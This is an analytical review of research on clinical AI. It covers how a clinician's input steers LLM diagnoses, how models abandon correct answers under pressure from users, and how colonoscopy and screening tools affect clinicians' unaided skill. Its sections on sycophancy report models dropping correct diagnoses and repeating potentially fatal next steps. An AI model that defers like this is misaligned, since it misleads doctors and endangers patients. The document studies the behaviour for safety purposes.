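### How a doctor's diagnosis comes back to her

Suppose the doctor treating the breathless man in the opening example consults a language model:

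1. She examines him and decides that his heart failure has worsened. She puts the chance of pulmonary embolism at 10%.
2. She types in his findings, followed by her own list: heart failure, pneumonia, a flare of chronic lung disease.
3. The model returns five diagnoses with heart failure at the top, each supported by findings from her message. Embolism isn't among them.
4. She reads this as a second opinion. She becomes surer of heart failure and takes the absence of embolism as a sign that he probably doesn't have one.
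5. She writes "heart failure" in his record, where the next doctor or the next tool will find it.

Her mistake comes in step 4, and its size depends on what the model would have listed without her opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this with lists that physicians had typed during the earlier trial. For one vignette, nine physicians had left out the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o listed that diagnosis in 162 of 180 runs (90%) when it read the vignette alone, but in only 4 of 180 (2.2%) when it also read the physicians' lists and their proposed next steps. This was the largest drop among the five vignettes with lists that omitted the correct diagnosis. In three of the others, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in every run either way, and in the fourth the rate fell from 100% to 77.5%.

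With rates like these, the doctor's list could make the model's failure to name embolism almost useless as evidence against it. Suppose that, without her list, the model names embolism in 90% of similar patients who have it and 50% of those who don't. Failure to name it then has a likelihood ratio of 10/50, or 0.2, and should lower her estimate of the probability of embolism from 10% to about 2%. If her list reduces those rates to 2% and 1%, the ratio is 98/99 and her estimate should stay at about 10%. The rates for patients without embolism are invented for illustration.

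The model's explanations may not help the clinician notice that her wording has shaped its advice. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect what produced an answer. The model can copy a diagnosis from her message and still support it with sound-looking reasons taken from the patient's findings. Lopez and colleagues measured only the model's output, so they did not test how doctors respond in step 4.

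### Sixty-one published cases, with and without a doctor's opinion

In their main experiment, Lopez and colleagues tested 21 configurations of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Each configuration analysed each case 20 times under three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and the case with misleading input. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. For the misleading version, the researchers deleted that diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed every model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

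The models' lists moved closer to the expert clinician's when the models saw her input. The share of runs that had at least three diagnoses in common with hers rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and for next steps the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this "content steering": after seeing a clinician's diagnoses or plans, a model includes more of them than it would have produced alone. Two competent readers of the same case will share some diagnoses without influencing each other, so the steering is only the increase over the model alone, about 28 percentage points for diagnoses.

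Steering is harder for a doctor to notice than sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. She can see when a model agrees with her, but she can't easily tell that a diagnosis presented as the model's own came from her message.

Expert input raised the share of runs that listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with significant gains in all 21 configurations. Misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, with significant drops in 14 configurations. The drop was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

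Much of the gain from expert input could be copying. GPT-5 without extra reasoning listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it worked alone. Copying the expert's list would have raised that to 100%, a gain of 24.5 points. The correct diagnosis also moved into first place more often in every configuration, which looks more like reasoning. But the expert's next steps included the tests that had led to the diagnosis, so they may have revealed the answer. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better reasoning from copying.

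The losses are a different kind of test, because a model that only repeated the misleading list would have scored zero. The average loss was 5.4 points, which means that most models added the clinician's diagnoses without dropping the correct one. The misleading input both left out the correct diagnosis and included bad next steps, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered the scores.

Models repeated many of those next steps, 246 of which other clinicians had rated for potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Judging by these percentages, there were only 27 potentially fatal steps, and a step counted as repeated if it appeared in even one of 20 runs. When the researchers kept only steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average across configurations fell from 32.1%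 to 5.3%. This also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

### What happened when the clinician admitted doubt

A model might rely less on a clinician's list if she says she is unsure of it. Lopez and colleagues tested this in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input. Without the statement, misleading input had lowered the models' scores by 10.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points, respectively. With it, GPT-5 and Gemini recovered the loss, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, slightly more than the 70.5% it achieved without clinician input. The models still benefited from expert input when the statement was added.

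That last result is odd because the same statement came before both good and bad lists, so it gave the model no way to distinguish them. A model that gave every list less weight should have lost some of the benefit from the expert's suggestions. Recognizing a correct diagnosis on someone else's list may be easier than thinking of it, so a model that checks the list more carefully could keep the good suggestions. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

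The statement had less effect on which diagnosis came first, helping Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doing little for the other two models. The models also repeated mildly and moderately harmful steps much less often when they were given the statement, told that the user was inexperienced, or both. But GPT-5 still repeated between 37.0% and 51.9% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 40.7% without either addition.

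In practice, a doctor who is confidently wrong won't say she is unsure, though her patient may need that statement most. A hospital could add the statement to every message automatically, which is close to what the researchers did.

### Conformist and dogmatic models

Doctors also argue with a tool after it has answered. To simulate this, Lopez and colleagues took the runs in which a model's list contained the correct diagnosis and asked each model to choose a final diagnosis from its own list. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. Both arguments used facts already in the case.

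The researchers define a model's corrigibility as the share of wrong choices that it corrected, and its susceptibility as the share of correct choices that it abandoned. The last column below combines the two on the assumption that the clinician is right in half of all disputes.

| Model | Wrong choices corrected | Correct choices abandoned | Correct after the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
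| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-80B, standard | 93.5% | 74.6% | 59% |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 70% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-80B, extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 53% |

GPT-4o and LLaMA almost always ended up with the clinician's diagnosis, so they were right about as often as she was and provided no check on her. Qwen3 with extended reasoning kept most of its choices, right or wrong, and did hardly better than GPT-4o on this measure.

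Extended reasoning mainly made GPT-5 less likely to switch diagnoses. If a switch to the correct diagnosis counts as a hit and a switch to the wrong one as a false alarm, its cut-off for switching (c) rose from −0.5 without extended reasoning to 1.1 with it. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished correct switches from wrong ones, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. The higher cut-off may be partly justified, because extended reasoning also made GPT-5's leading diagnosis correct more often. The d′ values are rough, since the hits and false alarms come from different runs and the cases a model got wrong at first were probably harder.

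In 20 of the 21 configurations, models switched more often to a plausible wrong diagnosis than to a weak one, but GPT-4o still gave up 78.5% of its correct choices for a diagnosis that an expert wouldn't have listed. GPT-5 without extra reasoning gave way more often when the clinician supplied reasons (45.7%) than when she only asserted her diagnosis (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way in 42.9% of runs when she supplied reasons and 73.9% when she supplied none, a pattern that is hard to defend.

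### Correct answers dropped under pressure

In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 800 questions from four medical question sets. After the first answer, a simulated user pressed the model for three turns by repeatedly asking it to check its answer, invoking the authority of a chief of medicine, offering a plausible but false physiological argument, or suggesting that a wrong answer was safer. None of these added a finding about the patient. The researchers counted a wrong change whenever a correct first answer had become wrong, whichever wrong answer replaced it.

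By the third turn, GPT-4o had dropped 16.2% of its correct answers after requests to check, 58.1% after appeals to safety, 63.1% after the false argument and 96.2% after pressure from the chief of medicine. Averaged over the four kinds of pressure, the steadiest of the other models kept 92% of its correct answers, while Llama-3.1-8B kept less than 2%.

A senior doctor's disagreement is some evidence that an answer is wrong, so a tool shouldn't necessarily ignore it. But GPT-4o had answered more than 96% of these questions correctly at first, so the odds that a given answer was right were at least 24 to 1. To justify giving up such an answer, the doctor's objection would have to be at least 24 times as likely when the answer was wrong as when it was right, and repeating the objection doesn't raise that ratio.

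In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates with a single challenge. They ran 1.2 million trials on 500 consumer health questions with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their definition is narrower, because the model must first answer correctly and then shift toward the user's particular false claim. This happened in 6.99% of trials. When the opening question contained the false claim, models endorsed it in 2.53% of trials, but in those trials they had no earlier answer to abandon.

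After an initial answer, the odds of a model giving way were 2.62 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson, and 2.19 times as high for a claimed medical student. Placing the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the overall rate only from 7.80% to 6.30%. Fabricated sources made models more likely to accept a false claim in the opening question but less likely to accept one raised later. Later claims without any source succeeded in 8.69% of trials, compared with 5.67% for those citing several invented sources, so a bare objection was again more effective.

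### Diagnoses that nobody proposed

A model can also drop its diagnosis without switching to the user's. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases, each written as a patient's own account of the illness. A simulated patient then stated a belief about the diagnosis over three turns, without adding any symptoms. The researchers varied how accurate the belief was, using the correct diagnosis, a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or a disease that doesn't exist.

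When the patient named a wrong or invented disease, models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. In another 19.5%, they switched to a diagnosis the patient hadn't suggested. They adopted close alternatives most often, at 32.1%, which suggests that they gave some weight to how well the patient's belief fitted the case. However, Gemma-3-27B adopted the invented disease in half of its conversations. Two models released in 2026 adopted it much less often, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, though Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of those conversations.

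When patients expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations, a higher rate than for three of the four kinds of patient who argued for a belief. A doctor who writes "are you sure?" may therefore get a new diagnosis that looks like fresh analysis, although neither she nor the patient has given a reason for it.

Models would change some diagnoses even if the patient didn't object, and Manoranjan and colleagues measured how often with a patient who only asked a neutral question. After that question, seven of the nine models changed at most 11.4% of the diagnoses they had rated with the highest confidence. When the patient expressed mild doubt, even the most consistent model changed 26.7% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B changed 93.5%.

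Changing a diagnosis isn't always a mistake, since many first diagnoses were wrong, especially in the harder of the two case collections. But on the easier collection, every model became less accurate after three turns in which the patient argued for a wrong belief. When that belief was a close alternative, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points.

The studies count different things, so their rates can't rank the models against one another:

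| Study | Pressure | What counts as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues | One argument for a plausible wrong diagnosis | From the correct diagnosis to the one argued for | 6.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 99.6% for LLaMA-3.3-70B |
| Xiao and colleagues | Three turns | From a correct first answer to any wrong answer | 16.2% to 96.2% for GPT-4o |
| Ping and colleagues | One challenge with a false claim | From a correct first answer toward that claim | 6.99% |
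| Manoranjan and colleagues | Three turns of a mistaken belief | Any new leading diagnosis, even if the first was wrong | 42.7% |

### New findings against repeated opinions

The crossed test applies to tools as well as doctors. A tool should change its advice when given a new finding, but not when the same opinion is repeated. The pressure experiments test only the response to repeated opinion. Zeng and Zhang (2026) come closest to testing both in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, but they presented the opinion they varied as the model's own earlier estimate, not a clinician's.

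One study used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, estimate the probability that each would need a ventilator within 24 hours. One experiment changed the patient's breathing measurements while keeping an earlier estimate fixed, and another did the reverse.

| What changed | Average change in the model's estimate |
|---|---|
| Breathing slightly, moderately or much worse | Up 16, 31 or 45 points |
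| Breathing slightly, moderately or much better | Down 12, 19 or 26 points |
| Redundant information added | 0.7 points in either direction |
| Earlier estimate raised from 10% to 90% | Up 26 points |

This is the "responsive but biased" pattern. The model's output changed with the patient's condition and barely changed with redundant information, but an arbitrary number still shifted it by 26 points. A real earlier estimate might deserve some weight if it reflected things missing from the current measurements, but the researchers chose this number themselves, so it contained no information about the patient.

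The result is also relevant to step 5 of the loop, in which a diagnosis enters the record and a later tool reads it. When Zeng and Zhang gave eight models their own real earlier estimates, average error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. However, a model can pass part of a crossed test and still predict poorly. Qwen3-8B scored only about 0.54 on the real patients, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

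The order in which a clinician enters the findings may matter too. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models 1,050 cases one finding at a time and let each model decide when to give a diagnosis. Changing the order of the early findings changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons. Part of this effect comes from answering too soon, because a model that stops after five findings has seen different evidence in each order. But outcomes often differed even when the model had seen the same sufficient evidence in both orders before answering.

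Feng and colleagues also compared repeating an earlier finding with inserting irrelevant text. Neither adds diagnostic information, yet the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Redundant information had hardly affected Qwen3-8B's probability estimates, so a model that passes this part of the test on one task can still fail it on another.

### A model that never changes its answer

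Like the rigid doctor in the crossed test, a model that never revised its answer would score perfectly if researchers counted only correct answers lost under pressure. This applies to the main measures used by Xiao and colleagues and Ping and colleagues, and to the headline rates from Manoranjan and colleagues, which leave out the patients whose belief was correct. Such a model could be dangerous on a ward, where a new blood result may overturn an earlier diagnosis.

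Xiao and colleagues trained models to resist pressure. After the training, Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.8% of its correct answers, up from under 2%. In a separate test, they then gave a model valid clinical evidence for the right answer after it had answered wrongly.

| Training method | Wrong answers corrected after valid evidence | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| PBT | 78.4% | 68.4% |
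| Xiao and colleagues' own method | 59.7% | 90.0% |

DuET-PD and PBT are earlier methods that train a model to resist bad arguments and accept good ones. The overall score counts a question as a success if the model keeps a correct answer under pressure or corrects a wrong one when given valid evidence. The new method scores much higher than either, even though its model ignored valid evidence four times out of ten.

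The overall score favours models that rarely change their answers, because most first answers were correct. After the new training, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 77% of the questions correctly at first. If every question counts equally, a model that started with that accuracy and never changed an answer would score about 77% overall, well ahead of both older methods. Lopez and colleagues report the two rates separately, so readers can spot a model that scores well overall but rarely changes its answers. But their simulated clinicians argued from facts already in the case, so even a high corrigibility score doesn't show that a model would respond to a new test result.

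## Whether repeated use changes the clinician's own standard

Most of the experiments so far measured how advice affects a single decision. A doctor who works with a tool every day may also come to judge patients differently when it is switched off. She may have learned a better standard from it, such as giving proper weight to a finding she used to neglect. She may have lost skill because she no longer practises what the tool does for her. Or she may be just as skilled but have moved her cut-off because the tool has changed the mix of patients she sees.

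These changes can look the same in a hospital's records. Hospitals judge colonoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. Suppose 40% of a doctor's patients have an adenoma and she finds one in 71% of those patients, so her detection rate is 28.4%. The rate would drop to 22.4% if she found one in only 56% of the patients who had one. It would also drop to 22.4% if her skill stayed the same but only 31.5% of her patients had an adenoma.

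Even if she is finding fewer adenomas, the rate doesn't show why. She may have become worse at recognizing them (a lower d′) or readier to dismiss a doubtful bump as harmless (a higher cut-off, c). The number of harmless polyps she removes would help distinguish these, because only a higher cut-off reduces that number.

### Outcomes that contradict the tool

Learning a better standard depends on noticing how patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The drug had the same effect in both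 groups, so the labels were uninformative.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
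| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the recoveries. The evidence for this in the first experiment is weaker than it looks. At the average treatment rates, a physician would have treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. Those numbers are too small to rule out a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points between the two groups' recovery rates after treatment. A physician who assumed that somebody had validated the AI on thousands of patients could reasonably have kept believing in a difference smaller than that.

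The physicians' own treatment choices would also have made the labels look right to anyone who counted recoveries by label without separating treated from untreated patients. The physicians gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30.

Lack of evidence does not explain the physicians' ratings well in the second experiment. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, which is enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 23 points. Some physicians may have taken "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments and close to their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. But that would not explain why they rated the drug 20 points lower for patients with the other label, who recovered just as often when treated.

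Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. Physicians had no patient histories and only two options, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. With an unfamiliar disease, deferring to the AI may have been sensible, and the researchers say they can't fully separate this from bias. The study also relied on participants to report truthfully that they were doctors. The experiments had no group without labels, and the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in internet users when the labels weren't presented as an AI's, so the problem may lie in labels generally. Sixty patients in one sitting also can't show what happens over months of practice.

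### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a long-run change in endoscopists examining real patients. Four Polish centres introduced a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. Afterwards, the tool was automatically on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

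In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, endoscopists' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before they began using the tool to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age group, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the tool made endoscopists less motivated and focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, but that experiment measured eye movements while the tool was on.

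The study is observational, and the AI tool was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of all patients, which limits adjustment for it. Nobody recorded how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so rushed inspections could also explain the fall.

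In the later period, endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials may exaggerate the benefit of such tools because AI has already made the doctors in their control groups worse. But the later rates with and without AI would also both be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Using the tool raised the detection rate by 13% in relative terms, compared with about 20% in a randomized trial of the same device. If the endoscopists had lost unaided skill, the gain should have been larger than usual, though the figures are too uncertain to settle the question.

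Detection fell most where it had been highest. At one centre it fell 12.1 points from 39.7%. Among the endoscopists, the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain why these groups fell most. It explains the fall across all four centres less well, because nobody had selected them for high results. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

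Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder reading, which they call "skill reallocation", in a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Endoscopists who can count on the tool to spot polyps might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the tool is absent or wrong. They also claim that the study shows reallocation already happening, which goes too far, because nobody measured whether anything else had improved. The researchers who ran the Polish study call it hypothesis-generating in their reply.

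### Later studies of unaided detection

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

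| Endoscopists | Before | With the tool | After removal | Adjusted odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The researchers had expected endoscopists to keep what they gained from the tool. The inexperienced group found more polyps while using it, but there is no clear sign that they learned a better standard or lost skill. Three of them performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer after its removal, so a modest gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. They also had about a year and a half more experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

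For the experienced group, the interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish one. Both results can still be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, and endoscopists in Poland may have missed mainly small growths, since the number of advanced adenomas there did not change.

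A Japanese study bears on the first of these explanations because its endoscopists worked both with and without a tool over the same three years. It covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without the tool, endoscopists with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates showed no significant change. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through practice alone, so the study can't show how they would have performed if the tool had never been introduced.

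None of these studies separates recognition from the cut-off. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that detection tools raise the removal of harmless polyps by about 11% to 39%, so part of the gain with a tool may come from a lower cut-off. An endoscopist who returned to her old cut-off when she stopped using the tool would then find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

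### A tool that changes the mix of cases

A clinician's cut-off can also move because disease becomes rarer or more common among the cases she sees. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They may have tried harder in a test, but laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect occurs mostly because people demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target.

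In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues found that people can broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. Participants saw 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. For some, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The change persisted when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to stay consistent. It also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

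Which effect occurs seems to depend on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues reported in 2021 that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each answer whether it was right, but reported more without that feedback. Clinical work falls between these two conditions, because a biopsy soon shows whether a reported cancer was real, but a missed one may not surface for years.

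A tool that filters cases could produce either effect. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans, 100 of them from patients with a disease, and passes the suspicious ones, from 80 diseased patients and 100 healthy ones, to a specialist. A ward doctor reads the other 820 scans, of which only 20 (2.4%) show the disease. Without feedback, she may start to see disease in shadows she used to ignore, but if she learns how rare the disease is among the scans she reads, she may instead raise her cut-off for diagnosing it.

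She would be justified in raising her cut-off, because the odds of disease among her scans have fallen from 1:9 to 1:40. If the stakes are unchanged, the signal-detection rule for responding to a tool's flag applies here too, and with a d′ of 1.68 she should raise c by ln(40/9)/1.68, or 0.89. If the tool then fails one weekend and she reads every scan with the new cut-off, her hit rate will fall from 80% to 48% and her false-alarm rate from 20% to 4%. An auditor who saw only the missed cases would conclude that she had lost skill, but her d′ is the same. She misses more cases because she has kept a cut-off that no longer suits her patients.

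The auditor could also be misled while the tool is working. The 20 diseased patients it did not pass on are probably the hardest to recognize, so the doctor's results on the scans it filtered out would look poor even if she read as well as ever.

### Labels made with the tool in view

All of these comparisons need a correct diagnosis to measure against. If the people who supply that diagnosis have seen the tool's answer, hospitals may become unable to notice that a clinician's standard has slipped.

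Suppose a tool is right in 85 of 100 cases and a specialist working alone is right in 90, with independent errors and only two possible diagnoses. They would agree in 78 cases. If the specialist instead sees the tool's answer before deciding and switches to it in half of the 22 disagreements, regardless of which answer is right, agreement rises to 89. Evaluators who treat her diagnoses as the truth would then put the tool's accuracy at 89%, although it is still 85%. Her own accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87.5%, because she gave up more right answers than wrong ones. If the developer then trains the next version on her diagnoses, the training data will include some of the old tool's errors.

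The rise in agreement can't reveal this, because it would also occur if she had yielded only when the tool was right. The diagnosis has to be established independently of the tool, as in the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, which Sánchez reviews. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds regardless of the tool's output. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra detections were offset by more missed cancers. When interval cancers are included, readers with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers and readers without it caught 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so readers with AI were better at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it. The trial measured these readers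 while they had the tool's help, so it can't show how well they would read without it.

### Notes written after a chatbot's report

Some evidence from ordinary practice suggests that advice has little effect on doctors' decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes. The chatbot then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the record. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own than for those who had not used it.

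To check whether specialists had simply adopted the reports, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 576 clinical notes on patients who had used the chatbot from 300 on patients who had not. It could not tell them apart, with an F1 score of 0.57 (P = 0.81). F1 combines the share of notes labelled "assisted" that were assisted with the share of assisted notes the classifier found. Separate comparisons of history-taking, examination, diagnoses, tests and treatments also showed no significant differences. Tao and colleagues call the result compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

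The result counts against wholesale copying, but the test could miss subtler changes. If the score refers to finding assisted notes, tossing a coin would also give about 0.57, and labelling every note "assisted" would give 0.79. The classifier may have had no difference to find, or it may have learned poorly from fewer than 600 training notes spread over 24 specialties. Assisted and unassisted notes can also look alike as groups even when the chatbot has changed individual diagnoses. If it led one doctor to write "gastritis" instead of "ulcer" and another to do the reverse, the overall mix would stay the same.

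A lasting change in the specialists' standard would be even harder to detect, because the same specialists treated patients with and without reports. If weeks of reading reports had led them to order more tests for everyone, the two sets of notes would still match. Notes from before the chatbot was introduced, or from doctors who never used it, would have helped reveal such a change. Ly and colleagues' comparison of emergency visits to the same physician has the same limitation.

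Of the 111 specialists, 72 said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. This suggests it had some influence on them, though they may have meant that it confirmed what they already thought.

The trial also illustrates the problem with labels. The chatbot's diagnoses matched the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes were blank. Across histories, diagnoses and tests, the chatbot's reports contradicted the notes in at most 5.7% of cases. But the specialists had read the chatbot's report before they wrote their notes, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that the reports were correct.

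### Unaided readings of fixed cases

A hospital could tell the three changes apart by having clinicians read a fixed set of cases without the tool, once before it arrives and then at regular intervals. Biopsy, surgery or long follow-up should have established each diagnosis, and nobody who settled a diagnosis should have seen the tool's output. Because the cases don't change, a change in the results can't come from a different mix of patients. A reader who starts with 80% hits and 20% false alarms might later show one of these patterns:

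| Change | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Better recognition | 88% | 12% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Lost skill | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Higher cut-off | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Lower cut-off | 92% | 40% | 1.66 | −0.58 |

A change in a reader's cut-off needs a further check, because a reader who used to be too cautious may have learned a better cut-off from the tool. The hospital can compare her new cut-off with the best one for its unfiltered patients. It can also have her read unfiltered cases for a few weeks, with feedback, and then test her again. Her cut-off should move back if it had drifted because of the filtered cases, and stay where it is if she had learned a better one.

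Readers who know that half of the test cases show disease will expect to find it, so the hospital should mix the cases into ordinary work a few at a time, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did. It also needs several equivalent sets of cases, or readers will begin to remember the answers. A department that has not yet received the tool should read the same cases, to show how much results change because of practice or a new guideline rather than the tool.

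With 50 diseased and 50 healthy cases, the margin of error for the change in one reader's d′ between two rounds is about 0.8, larger than the loss of 0.63 in the table. Averaging over 20 readers reduces it to about 0.2, so such a programme can monitor a department long before it can judge an individual. Sánchez also proposes auditing unaided competence and recording how often clinicians disagree with the tool, but stresses that nobody has yet shown that either works as a safety measure.

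In colonoscopy, recorded videos can test whether an endoscopist recognizes an adenoma, but not whether she exposes the part of the bowel where it lies. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. A hospital could choose those practice sessions at random and record adenomas, harmless polyps and inspection time, starting months before it introduced the tool. If the patients were comparable, a fall in adenomas found with no fall in harmless polyps would suggest poorer recognition, while a fall in both would suggest a higher cut-off.

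## Whether explanations, warnings and accuracy cues reduce harmful reliance

If clinicians accept too much bad advice from a decision-support tool, a hospital can add explanations of its suggestions, warnings about the tool or accuracy cues. These remedies work if they reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. In signal detection terms, accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, so a remedy should raise d′, which measures how well clinicians distinguish the two kinds of advice. A remedy that only shifts the cut-off makes clinicians less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong.

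A remedy can reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice and still do harm overall. Suppose a clinician disagrees with a tool about 100 patients, and the tool is right about 80 of them and the clinician about the other 20. A warning cuts her acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30%, and of right advice from 50% to 44%. She avoids 4 errors but makes 4.8 new ones. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong.

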